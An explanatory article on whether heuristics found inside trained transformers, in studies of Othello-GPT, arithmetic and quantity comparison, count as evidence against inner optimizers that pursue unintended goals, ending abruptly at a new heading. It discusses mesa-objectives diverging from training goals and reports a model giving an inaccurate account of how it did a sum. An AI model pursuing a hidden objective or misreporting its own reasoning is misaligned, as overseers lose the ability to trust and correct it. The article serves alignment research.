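# Does reliance on heuristics show that trained networks lack internal search?

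## What counts as search inside a trained network?

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes its program line by line. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the outputs score well on some measure. A good score doesn't establish which algorithm the trained network runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the computation inside the network as well as its outputs.

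The question matters for AI safety because training might produce a network that itself searches over plans in pursuit of a goal, and that goal might not be the one its developers intended. Researchers call such a network an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. When they examine the internals of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, they often find a large collection of heuristics, which are simple rules that each respond to some feature of the input and are often right. Some researchers infer from this that inner optimizers are unlikely. The strength of that inference depends a lot on the definition of search, and people in this debate have used quite different ones.

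A walker enters a small maze from the west and stands at a fork. The north corridor reaches the exit in six steps and the east corridor in ten. A network receives the map and has to output the walker's first step from the fork. The right answer is north, and at least four sorts of computation would produce it. The network might use a lookup table that pairs this exact maze with the answer "north". It might apply local rules, such as "at a fork, take the left-hand corridor" and "turn back at a dead end". It might look ahead along one path, work out that north leads to a second fork within reach of the exit, and output "north" partly because of its internal representation of that second fork. Or it might trace both corridors to the exit, compare their lengths, and output the first step of the shorter route.

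All four produce the same output on this maze, so watching the network solve it cannot distinguish them. Walling off the north corridor just past the second fork can. The lookup table either has no entry for the altered maze or, if it matches mazes loosely, still returns "north". The left-hand rule sends the walker up the blocked corridor and back again. What the one-path network does depends on whether it can start on another path when the first runs into a wall. The network that compares routes outputs "east" at once. The internal algorithm matters in practice because people deploy AI systems in situations that training never covered, and what a system does there depends on how it was getting the right answers before.

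### A forward pass

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the standard transformer. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and could be grid squares in a maze-solver. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations.

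Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It has several "heads" that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens it can read from, then brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. In the maze, a head could bring to the starting square the information that the square to the north is open. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies the same nonlinear transformation separately at each position. It often builds new features from what attention has gathered, or retrieves stored facts.

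Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial representation of the input and each further term is what one component wrote. This additive structure is a large part of why transformers are open to dissection at all: a researcher can take out one term, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the computation run.

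The fixed stack of layers also limits what a network could be doing. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that information only travels upward through the layers within a forward pass, which caps the number of sequential steps. The layers of a standard transformer also don't share weights, so if an algorithm needs the same subroutine five times in a row, training has to build it in five different places. A maze network can examine many squares in parallel, but it cannot keep extending a route until it reaches the exit. A language model can get around the limit on sequential steps by writing out intermediate steps as text and reading them back in later forward passes.

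### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe is the easiest way to test whether the maze network represents the second fork before it outputs its first step. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the network's activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ from an activation vector $h$. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged. If the probe then identifies the second fork in mazes it was not trained on, the activations contain this information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

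Even if a probe can decode a future square from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. Barez and colleagues give several reasons. The probe may be detecting a correlated property instead, later layers may never read the information, or a probe with enough capacity may be doing the computation itself. The lookup-table network illustrates the last possibility. Its activations must at least identify the maze, and the maze determines where the second fork is, so a powerful enough probe will decode the future square even though the network does not look ahead.

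*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed by experiment that a probe can recover a property from a model that doesn't use it for its task. In the paper's running example, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the property to recover is the tense of the main verb. The experimenters compared models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data, where the property could not be used to do the task. Probes performed about equally well on both. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest. *Searching for Search* gives an example from chess, where a probe that appears to read "king safety" from the game-playing program AlphaZero might be picking up the number of pieces left on the board.

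One partial remedy is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first one's. This guards against probes that succeed through their own capacity, but it does not show that the network uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with the output, with grammatical structure and much else recoverable from it. Surplus information is therefore to be expected, and a decodable future step could be part of it. A failed probe is not decisive either, because the information may be there in a format the probe cannot read.

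To show that a network uses some piece of information, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see what happens to the output. Ablation does this by setting an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. This is imprecise because one activation can carry many pieces of information, and ablation removes them all.

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the output shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation was carrying information about which landmark it was. For the maze, the researcher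 can use two versions that differ only in whether the square beyond the second fork is open or walled, and copy the activations at that square from the walled version into the run on the open one. If the first step changes from north to east, the network was using its representation of a square it had not yet reached.

Patching an activation from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the normal run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. These tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough by itself, disabling one changes nothing, even though both contribute to the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that language models contain such backups: attention heads that are normally idle take over when a researcher disables the main ones, and in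 one set of experiments they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An ablation with no visible effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was unused. Positive results apply only to the difference between the two chosen inputs, and only to inputs of that type.

Probes and interventions also combine. In amnesic probing a researcher takes the direction $w$ along which a probe reads a property, and removes it from the activation:

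$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If performance falls after information is erased from a network, the network probably relied on that information, though Barez and colleagues warn that the erasure may have damaged neighbouring information too. If performance doesn't fall, the network may be using a redundant copy stored elsewhere.

### Optimizers that produce optimizers

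The vocabulary of inner optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training meets this definition because it searches through possible parameters for ones that do well. It is called the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective. If the trained network also meets the definition, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and its criterion is its mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network running this kind of algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it.

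On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but does no searching, because its designer had already searched for a shape that works. Similarly, an observer would say that the maze network with the lookup table has the goal of reaching the exit, but nothing inside the network scores options. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that an observer would infer the "behavioural objective", to distinguish it from the mesa-objective.

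The distinction matters because a mesa-objective may match the base objective in training and diverge from it later. In another of the paper's mazes, training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door happens to be red. The agent could have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. If it learned to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it will competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. Such a failure may or may not require search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. They also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one.

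### Selection, control and general-purpose search

Abram Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* that this definition captures only one of two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try out explicitly given options, get feedback on how good each is, and return one at the end. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly proposes a solution and scores it, is a typical example. A control process follows a single path, so every decision matters. Demski's prototypical example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors and gets only one flight. The missile may contain a simple model of where the target is, but if it computes its course from a formula without comparing alternatives, it has no "goal" in the mesa-optimizer sense. Thermostats and plants are also controllers. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it, since it must play one game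 well and picks each move by examining many.

In the maze, comparing the corridors is selection, and following the left-hand rule is control. The boundary is less firm than these examples suggest. An efficient search has to decide which option to examine next, and this is a control problem because each evaluation uses resources that the search cannot recover. If evaluations use too many resources, selection becomes control because the system must commit to one option. Conversely, *Searching for Searching for Search* observes that one could describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". It adds that a network with a limited number of steps can only approximate an open-ended search, using heuristics, which makes the distinction even less clear inside a network. Demski leaves open the possibility that selection and control are ways of analysing a system more than kinds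 of system.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defines search more broadly in *What's General-Purpose Search*. He counts as general-purpose search any process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves it, however it arrives at the plan. He disputes the picture of search as "babble and prune", in which a system generates whole candidate plans and throws out the bad ones. People planning a trip to the grocery store rarely do this. They notice that free time is the tight constraint, find a gap in the calendar, and then choose a shop near wherever they will be. Standard route-finding algorithms likewise build a route from Los Angeles to Seattle out of solutions to smaller problems, such as getting to Sacramento.

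This kind of search regularly uses heuristics. One general way to produce them is to ignore some of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. For example, if a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line, so straight-line distance roughly indicates which corridor to explore first. The same heuristic works for any exit. For johnswentworth, the distinguishing feature of general search is that it is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery can find a route to a different destination when given one.

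This definition may be too broad. In a comment on the essay, Oliver Sourbut objected that it seems to cover matrix inversion as a way of fitting a line to data, which computes the answer directly, without evaluating any options. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that propose options and evaluate them. That usage seems better for interpreting experiments, because it gives experimenters something specific to look for. From here on, "internal search" has this narrow sense, and "general search" means the retargetable kind. The broad notion is still useful to experimenters because, as *Searching for Search* points out, a network might search over constraints instead of solutions, for example over the doorways that every route to the exit must pass through. An experimenter who looked only for complete candidate routes would miss that search.

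### Five claims of increasing strength

Reports that a network "plans" or "searches" can rest on very different findings, so this section separates five claims. Their order was chosen for this reference and is not an established scale in the field.

| Claim | What it means in the maze | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A future step is decodable. | A probe reads the second fork from the activations before the first step. | Probe accuracy well above a control baseline |
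| 2. The network uses that future step (look-ahead). | Altering the representation of the second fork alters the first step. | Activation patching or ablation |
| 3. The network compares several candidate futures (search). | Activations carry both corridors, and both affect the choice. | Interventions on the rejected route as well as the chosen one |
| 4. The choice follows an internal evaluation (an objective). | Changing the internal "six" to "twelve" turns the first step from north to east. | Interventions on the evaluation that leave the routes alone |
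| 5. The same machinery serves many objectives (general search). | Writing in a different exit yields a route to that exit. | Retargeting to a range of goals, including unfamiliar ones |

Claims 3 and 4 together come close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a mesa-optimizer. The claims are not strictly nested. Planning, meaning forming a sequence of actions and judging it by its predicted consequences, requires claim 2 and some form of evaluation, but a planner could in principle consider only one sequence. A thermostat with a stored target temperature has something like an objective but doesn't compare futures, and a general search that works through constraints may never hold two complete routes at once.

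The step from claim 2 to claim 3 is easy to overlook, because a network shown to use a future move looks much like one that is searching. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports causal evidence that a chess network uses moves further along a single line of play, and lists among its limitations that it did not test whether the network compares several lines. Testing that is harder, because the experimenter has to find a line of play inside the network that never appears on the board.

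## What did studies find when transformers used heuristics?

Much of the evidence that transformers use heuristics comes from tasks simpler than chess: tracking a changing state, listing the legal moves in a board game, and doing sums. Each task has a familiar step-by-step procedure, but researchers mostly found that the trained transformers used other methods. These methods varied a good deal between tasks, and some looked more like an efficient parallel algorithm than a bag of heuristics.

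### Shortcuts through a sequence of steps

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string has an even number of 1s and 1 if it has an odd number. The obvious way to compute it is to read from left to right and keep one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. On the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, the memory goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, so the parity is 0. That takes six sequential steps, and a string of 100 bits would take 100. A transformer with eight layers has too few sequential steps to run this method on a string that long.

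A transformer can compute whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even with a single layer. An attention head that weights all the bits so far equally can supply a running count of the 1s. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4. The MLP at each position then replaces the count with its remainder on division by 2, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The layer computes all positions in parallel because none depends on the result at the previous position.

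Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out how far this trick extends. They studied semiautomata, which are machines with a finite set of states and a fixed rule for updating the state after each input:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after $t$ inputs and $\sigma_t$ is the input at step $t$. Parity is a case with two states. A network that applies the rule literally needs about as many layers as there are inputs, $T$. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$, and they proved that a shortcut with depth of order $\log T$ always exists. The construction treats each input as a function on states (for parity, "flip" or "keep"), combines neighbouring functions in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. A hundred inputs take about seven rounds.

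Transformers can simulate many semiautomata at a depth that doesn't depend on $T$. For example, suppose a walker on a line of squares with a wall at each end moves left or right unless a wall blocks the move. Two layers are enough to compute the walker's final position, because the network can find the most recent contact with a wall and add up the moves since then.

These constructions are exact, so they aren't heuristics in the sense of rules that are often but not always right. They matter because a network may skip the step-by-step procedure and still compute the right answer by a general method.

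Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, with strings of 100 inputs. Training used at most a million of the at least $2^{100}$ possible strings, so the networks couldn't have memorised the task. For every semiautomaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training went on.

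Accuracy also fell when the experimenters changed the proportion of 1s in the parity strings or used strings longer than those in training. The counting method could explain this. A random string of 100 bits nearly always has between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is even gets almost no training on strings with 80. Liu and colleagues sorted the parity errors by count and found that they fitted this explanation. Recurrent networks, which do apply the update rule one input at a time, kept perfect accuracy. So did transformers trained to write out intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent tokens.

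Liu and colleagues looked at attention patterns in a few of the networks and found heads that detect walls in the walker task, as their construction predicts. They did not analyze the networks neuron by neuron, and they do not claim to know which solution each network learned.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is an 8-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives only the list of moves so far and has to predict which moves are legal next.

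Early studies found that the network builds an internal representation of the board, although it was never given one. Probes can read the state of each square from the network's activations, with accuracy above 99 per cent from the end of layer 4 onward, provided the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move. Editing the represented board changes the predicted moves to match. The network therefore seems to reconstruct the board first and then derive the legal moves from it. These studies did not explain how it does either.

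Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager looked at both stages in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report. One rule they found involves a neuron in an early layer. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

Suppose Black plays A4 when White holds B4 and C4 and Black holds D4. The move traps the two white discs and turns them black. White moves next, so from White's side all three squares now belong to the opponent, and the rule is right. But the rule checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, not who holds them, and it does not check D4. If D4 is empty and Black's move was legal because of a diagonal, the discs on B4 and C4 stay white, and the rule pushes the network toward the wrong state for both squares. When the rule is wrong, the network takes longer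 to settle on the state of these squares, but later layers usually correct the error.

This kind of correction seems common. The probability that the network's internal board assigns to a square often rises and falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if many fallible rules were adding and subtracting evidence.

For the second stage, Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal and looked for neurons that fire when one of a small group of these patterns is on the board. About 75 per cent of the patterns belonged to a group that some neuron in layers 4 to 6 detected almost without error. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the corresponding move by about 15 per cent. Those neurons may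 even out the probabilities, since the network's target is a uniform distribution over legal moves.

The report's best guess is that the network uses only a bag of independent heuristics, though it acknowledges that its evidence cannot rule out "a single succinct algorithm in addition to these rules". It also suggests that Othello-GPT may be untypical, because a network this large has plenty of room to memorise rules for such a small game.

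### How independent are the rules?

Singh, Wen and colleagues, including Karvonen and Rager, automated this analysis in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict how strongly it fires from the state of the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons of this kind with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

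Singh and colleagues also tested particular rules. For each square, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal and ablated the neurons that respond to it. As a control, they measured the effect on positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Excluding the middle squares, the move lost at least 99 per cent of its probability in 7.7 per cent of the target positions and 0.76 per cent of the controls. That tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. But the move kept more than 1 per cent of its original probability in over 90 per cent of the target positions, and the researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

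There is mild evidence against treating neurons as rules. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a compact tree. The method may partly explain this, since a tree of depth four cannot express a rule with five conditions. But Singh and colleagues also cite work from 2025 that found "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership across the whole board from one move to the next and do not consist of local rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that a collection of separate probes ignores the distinction between squares and colours, and finds structure that the probe directions share. This concerns how the network stores the board, so the rules that compute the board could still be separate.

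A succinct algorithm for tracking an Othello board may be hard to implement in a transformer. A programmer would write one component that works out which discs flip, and apply it after every move. That component needs the colours on the board before the move, which depend on earlier flips. Othello-GPT finishes computing the board state only around layer 5, and a later position cannot feed that result into its own early layers. The network therefore has to work with half-computed information about the past, and one way to do so is to use rules that are probably right. A reply in the discussion of the 2024 report called it plausible that the network is already close to the best its architecture allows.

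All 1,036 patterns are instances of the one-sentence rule for legal moves, and a transformer that checks the whole board in parallel has to repeat that check for every square and direction. The number of patterns therefore doesn't show whether the network uses separate heuristics or a single algorithm. Complexity theorists face a similar problem when they describe algorithms as circuits, and they ask whether a short program could generate the whole circuit. By that standard, the neurons that detect legal moves could be a short algorithm laid out in parallel. The A4 rule is harder to explain this way because it leaves out conditions that the real rule needs.

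The network's small errors also suggest that it uses heuristics. Its top-ranked move is illegal only about 0.01 per cent of the time. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) applied a stricter test by measuring the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. This stays low but increases as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. A simple Othello program would give illegal moves no probability.

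The training data also matter. Cao and colleagues recount an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of the network trained on championship games instead of random ones. It sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network had learned the statistics of typical play much better than it had learned to track the state of the board.

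### Arithmetic by adding up votes

Othello-GPT is a small network with one task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same kind of mechanism in general-purpose language models, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models were given short prompts such as "226 – 68 =", covering the four basic operations and numbers up to 300, and had to answer immediately, in a single token.

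The researchers first located the components that affect the answer. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which they studied most closely, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

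Repeating the procedure for individual neurons showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough. To see what each of these does, the researchers recorded its activation for every pair of numbers and checked which answers it makes more likely. Each neuron $n$ has an activation $a_n$, which depends on the input, and a fixed vector $v_n$, which it writes into the residual stream in proportion to that activation. Leaving out some rescaling, these neurons together contribute

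$$\mathrm{score}(r) = \sum_n a_n \,(v_n \cdot u_r)$$

to the score of a possible answer $r$, where $u_r$ is the vector that the model uses to read out the token for $r$. The model favours the answer with the highest total score, so one can think of each neuron as casting votes for a set of answers.

Nikankin and colleagues give four randomly chosen examples of neurons that matter for addition, and three of them fit the sum 92 + 72 = 164.

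| Neuron | What activates it | Does 92 + 72 fit? | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, no. 10226 | Numbers up to about 100 | Yes | No direct vote for the sum |
| Layer 17, no. 1463 | Numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5 | Yes, both do | No direct vote for the sum |
| Layer 31, no. 2919 | Results with a 6 in the tens place, especially those ending in 64 | Yes | Raises 164, 163, 464, 363 and similar numbers |
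| Layer 31, no. 9208 | Results between about 240 and 300 | No | Would raise 250 to 259 |

The neurons in layers 16 and 17 respond to the inputs and probably supply information to later layers. Neuron 2919 promotes 164, but it also promotes 163 and 464, so other neurons have to separate these candidates. One that responds to even results would favour 164 over 163, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 would rule out 464. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of both general types, along with others that respond when the two numbers are equal. No single neuron needs to compute the exact sum, as long as their combined effect gives the right answer the highest score.

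The components that the patching picked out have a "faithfulness" of 0.96. When the researchers fixed everything else at its average activation, the score of the right answer, relative to the highest-scoring token, kept 96 per cent of its advantage over a fully ablated model. This does not mean that those components alone get 96 per cent of sums right. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Accuracy started at 95 per cent, and removing all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 points on sums that fit that type and by less on other sums. The remaining heuristics evidently still contributed much to the answers. In Pythia, removing just 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their heuristics applied to the particular sum, brought accuracy close to zero.

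The researchers also asked why the model gets some sums wrong. On average, the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that too few heuristics applied to them. But the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. In Pythia, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest training checkpoint with good arithmetic, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

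The labels are less exact than the percentages suggest. The researchers defined the types by looking at activation patterns, and they counted a neuron as a match if 60 per cent of its strongest inputs fitted the type. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must depend on roughly the actual sum or difference, so "heuristic" here includes some approximate arithmetic. All four models read whole numbers as single tokens, up to about 1,000 in the two Llama models and 520 in the other two. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work more like the method taught in schools.

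### What later work on arithmetic found

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related division of labour in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how it adds 36 and 59 using features, patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts and that are often easier to interpret than single neurons. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. A parallel pathway works out the last digit, using a feature that acts like an addition-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

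When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the computation they traced contains no such step.

The entry in the addition table also fires in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next number depends on adding a duration to a starting time, and in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication follows from the volume number. When the researchers swapped it for the entry for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore reuses a small piece of arithmetic in very different contexts, and it would be misleading to call this a memorised response to sums. The tracing method does not capture why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and some interventions need to be unnaturally strong to have an effect. The same group found that this model picks rhyming words in advance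 when it writes verse, so a model can use heuristics for one task and planning for another.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested reuse more systematically in three Llama models. They presented the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that matter in all three formats. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the format. On multiplication, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75 per cent in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in word problems. The researchers then tested whether the failures came from a different mechanism. They took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction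 and 80 to 85 per cent of those in multiplication. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. The transfer test is a little less informative than it looks, because the copied activations come from late layers and already carry much of the right answer. It shows that the failed run can use these activations, but not why it failed to produce them. Removing the shared neurons damages arithmetic in every format, which is stronger evidence for a shared circuit. The study covers only simple whole-number arithmetic in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

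Naganna and colleagues list several alternatives to the "bag of heuristics" account, including one in which models represent numbers geometrically and add them by operating on that geometry. The heuristic and geometric accounts may partly describe the same mechanism at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers with remainder 2 when divided by 5 is periodic, and we would expect periodic features in a model that places numbers on circles.

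Comparing quantities gives a clearer case of rules that are wrong in predictable ways. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of

$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2),$$

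where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. In this example, using logarithms to base 10, the numbers contribute about 1.96 in favour of 110 cm and the units contribute 2 in favour of 1.2 m. The total is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger, but only just.

The models did well when $M$ was far from zero and much worse when it was close. Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple regressions to the models' preferences to find out what drives their choices. For one of the Qwen3 models, they looked at close comparisons of metric lengths, where the larger number usually comes with the smaller unit. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76 per cent of the variation in the model's preference, while the exact value of $M$ explained 2 per cent. A model that converted both lengths to the same unit before comparing them would not behave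 like this.

The researchers then altered the parts of the activations that track the difference in numbers and the difference in units. The answers shifted as predicted more often than when they altered other candidate variables. Those predictions came from adding the two exact differences, so the interventions support the choice of variables, but the evidence that the models use them only coarsely comes from the regressions. Sasaki and colleagues studied short, immediate answers and did not test models that write out their reasoning, which could convert the units in text first.

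### Would a good solution need search?

The parity task involves no choice between alternatives, because each string leads to exactly one state, and a good solution counts the 1s. Tracking a walker between two walls involves no choice either, because the input already contains the moves and the network only has to compute where they lead. Planning might help if the task were to find moves that bring the walker to a given square.

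Othello-GPT is trained on games of random legal moves and gets no reward for winning, so it is a weaker candidate for internal search than its game setting suggests. A good solution checks whether a move to each empty square is legal on the current board. This is a search over squares in a loose sense, but the checks can run independently, and the task doesn't require the network to rank the legal moves or work out what happens after them.

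Addition, subtraction and multiplication can be done directly, without considering alternative answers. Long division, as schools teach it, involves trying out digits, but for numbers up to 300 a network can use a table or a set of ranges instead. Comparing two quantities is the closest to search in form, because it has two candidates and a measure for comparing them. However, both candidates are already in the prompt, and the best method is to convert one unit and compare the two numbers.

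A transformer that had to win at Othello would face a different problem, because the value of a move depends on how the opponent can reply.

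## Do heuristics count as evidence against an inner optimizer?

Written out in full, the argument from these findings to the absence of inner optimizers runs as follows:

1. In the transformers that researchers have taken apart, most of the computation they could identify consists of simple rules working in parallel.
2. A network that works by such rules does not search over actions or plans.
3. So the networks studied so far do not search.
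4. Training produces the same kind of mechanism in other networks, including larger ones with harder tasks.
5. So trained networks in general are unlikely to search.
6. An inner optimizer has to search according to an objective represented inside it.
7. So trained networks are unlikely to contain inner optimizers.

Steps 3, 5 and 7 follow from the others. Step 6 repeats Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The work on Othello and arithmetic supports step 1 reasonably well, though parts of those networks remain unexplained. The argument therefore depends on whether heuristics exclude search (step 2) and whether the results carry over to other networks (step 4). Some people defend step 4 separately, based on how training works. For example, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that deep learning lacks the properties that led natural selection to produce an inner optimizer.

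The conclusion also comes in three strengths. The strongest is that trained networks don't search at all. A weaker one is that they don't search within a forward pass. This would still allow a maze network to write out both routes with their lengths, read them back and pick the shorter. The weakest is that networks don't search over a simple explicit objective. A network could then compare both corridors within a single forward pass, as long as no compact part of it scores every corridor by the same standard. It might favour short routes in some mazes and wide corridors in others, through computations spread over many neurons.

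*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* quotes a prediction of this last kind by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah expected the heuristics in AI systems to become more general as the systems became more powerful, without separating neatly into an objective, a world model and a search procedure. Someone could accept this and still think that the systems compare plans. The Othello and arithmetic studies looked at answers that a network gives immediately, so they are evidence only about single forward passes. They provide almost no evidence about models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

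### The compression argument

The main theoretical reason to expect inner search is that it can be a compact way to behave well. Hubinger and colleagues observe that training tends to favour simple solutions, either through an explicit penalty on the parameters or through a bias built into the architecture. Some tasks need a very complex policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation). A procedure that works out the right action when a situation arises may take much less space to store than the full policy.

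Their example is a network that has to output the path through one long maze. If the maze has 10,000 left-or-right turns, listing them takes 10,000 bits. A short path-finding program might take a few thousand bits however long the maze is. So if training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it could produce a program that solves all mazes, even though the network was trained on only one.

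Variety in the task pushes in the same direction. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which an environment has $N$ different instances and each needs its own policy. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses to each instance, or on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimization itself whenever it runs, which costs $f(x)$ bits of training. Training then favours the value

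$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right).$$

Training has to spread its tuning across all $N$ instances, but the network can apply all of its search to the current instance. Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits and each bit of run-time search uses up 50 bits of training. With 10 instances, a network without search gets 100 bits per instance, and one with 10 bits of search gets only 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 instances, the network without search gets 1 bit per instance and the one with search gets 10.5. With these numbers, search helps once there are more than 50 instances. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, including the assumption that the training needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on the environment.

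"Risks from Learned Optimization" also gives several reasons why training might not find search. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would not improve a network trained on it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search algorithm might be useless until most of it is in place. A penalty on running time would favour heuristics worked out in advance, and Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest Boolean circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. In 2019 developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, and the paper says that such models would generally be networks of "highly-tuned heuristics". Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the worry about mesa-optimizers, would therefore not have been surprised by the heuristics researchers found in Othello-GPT.

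### Search under a fixed budget

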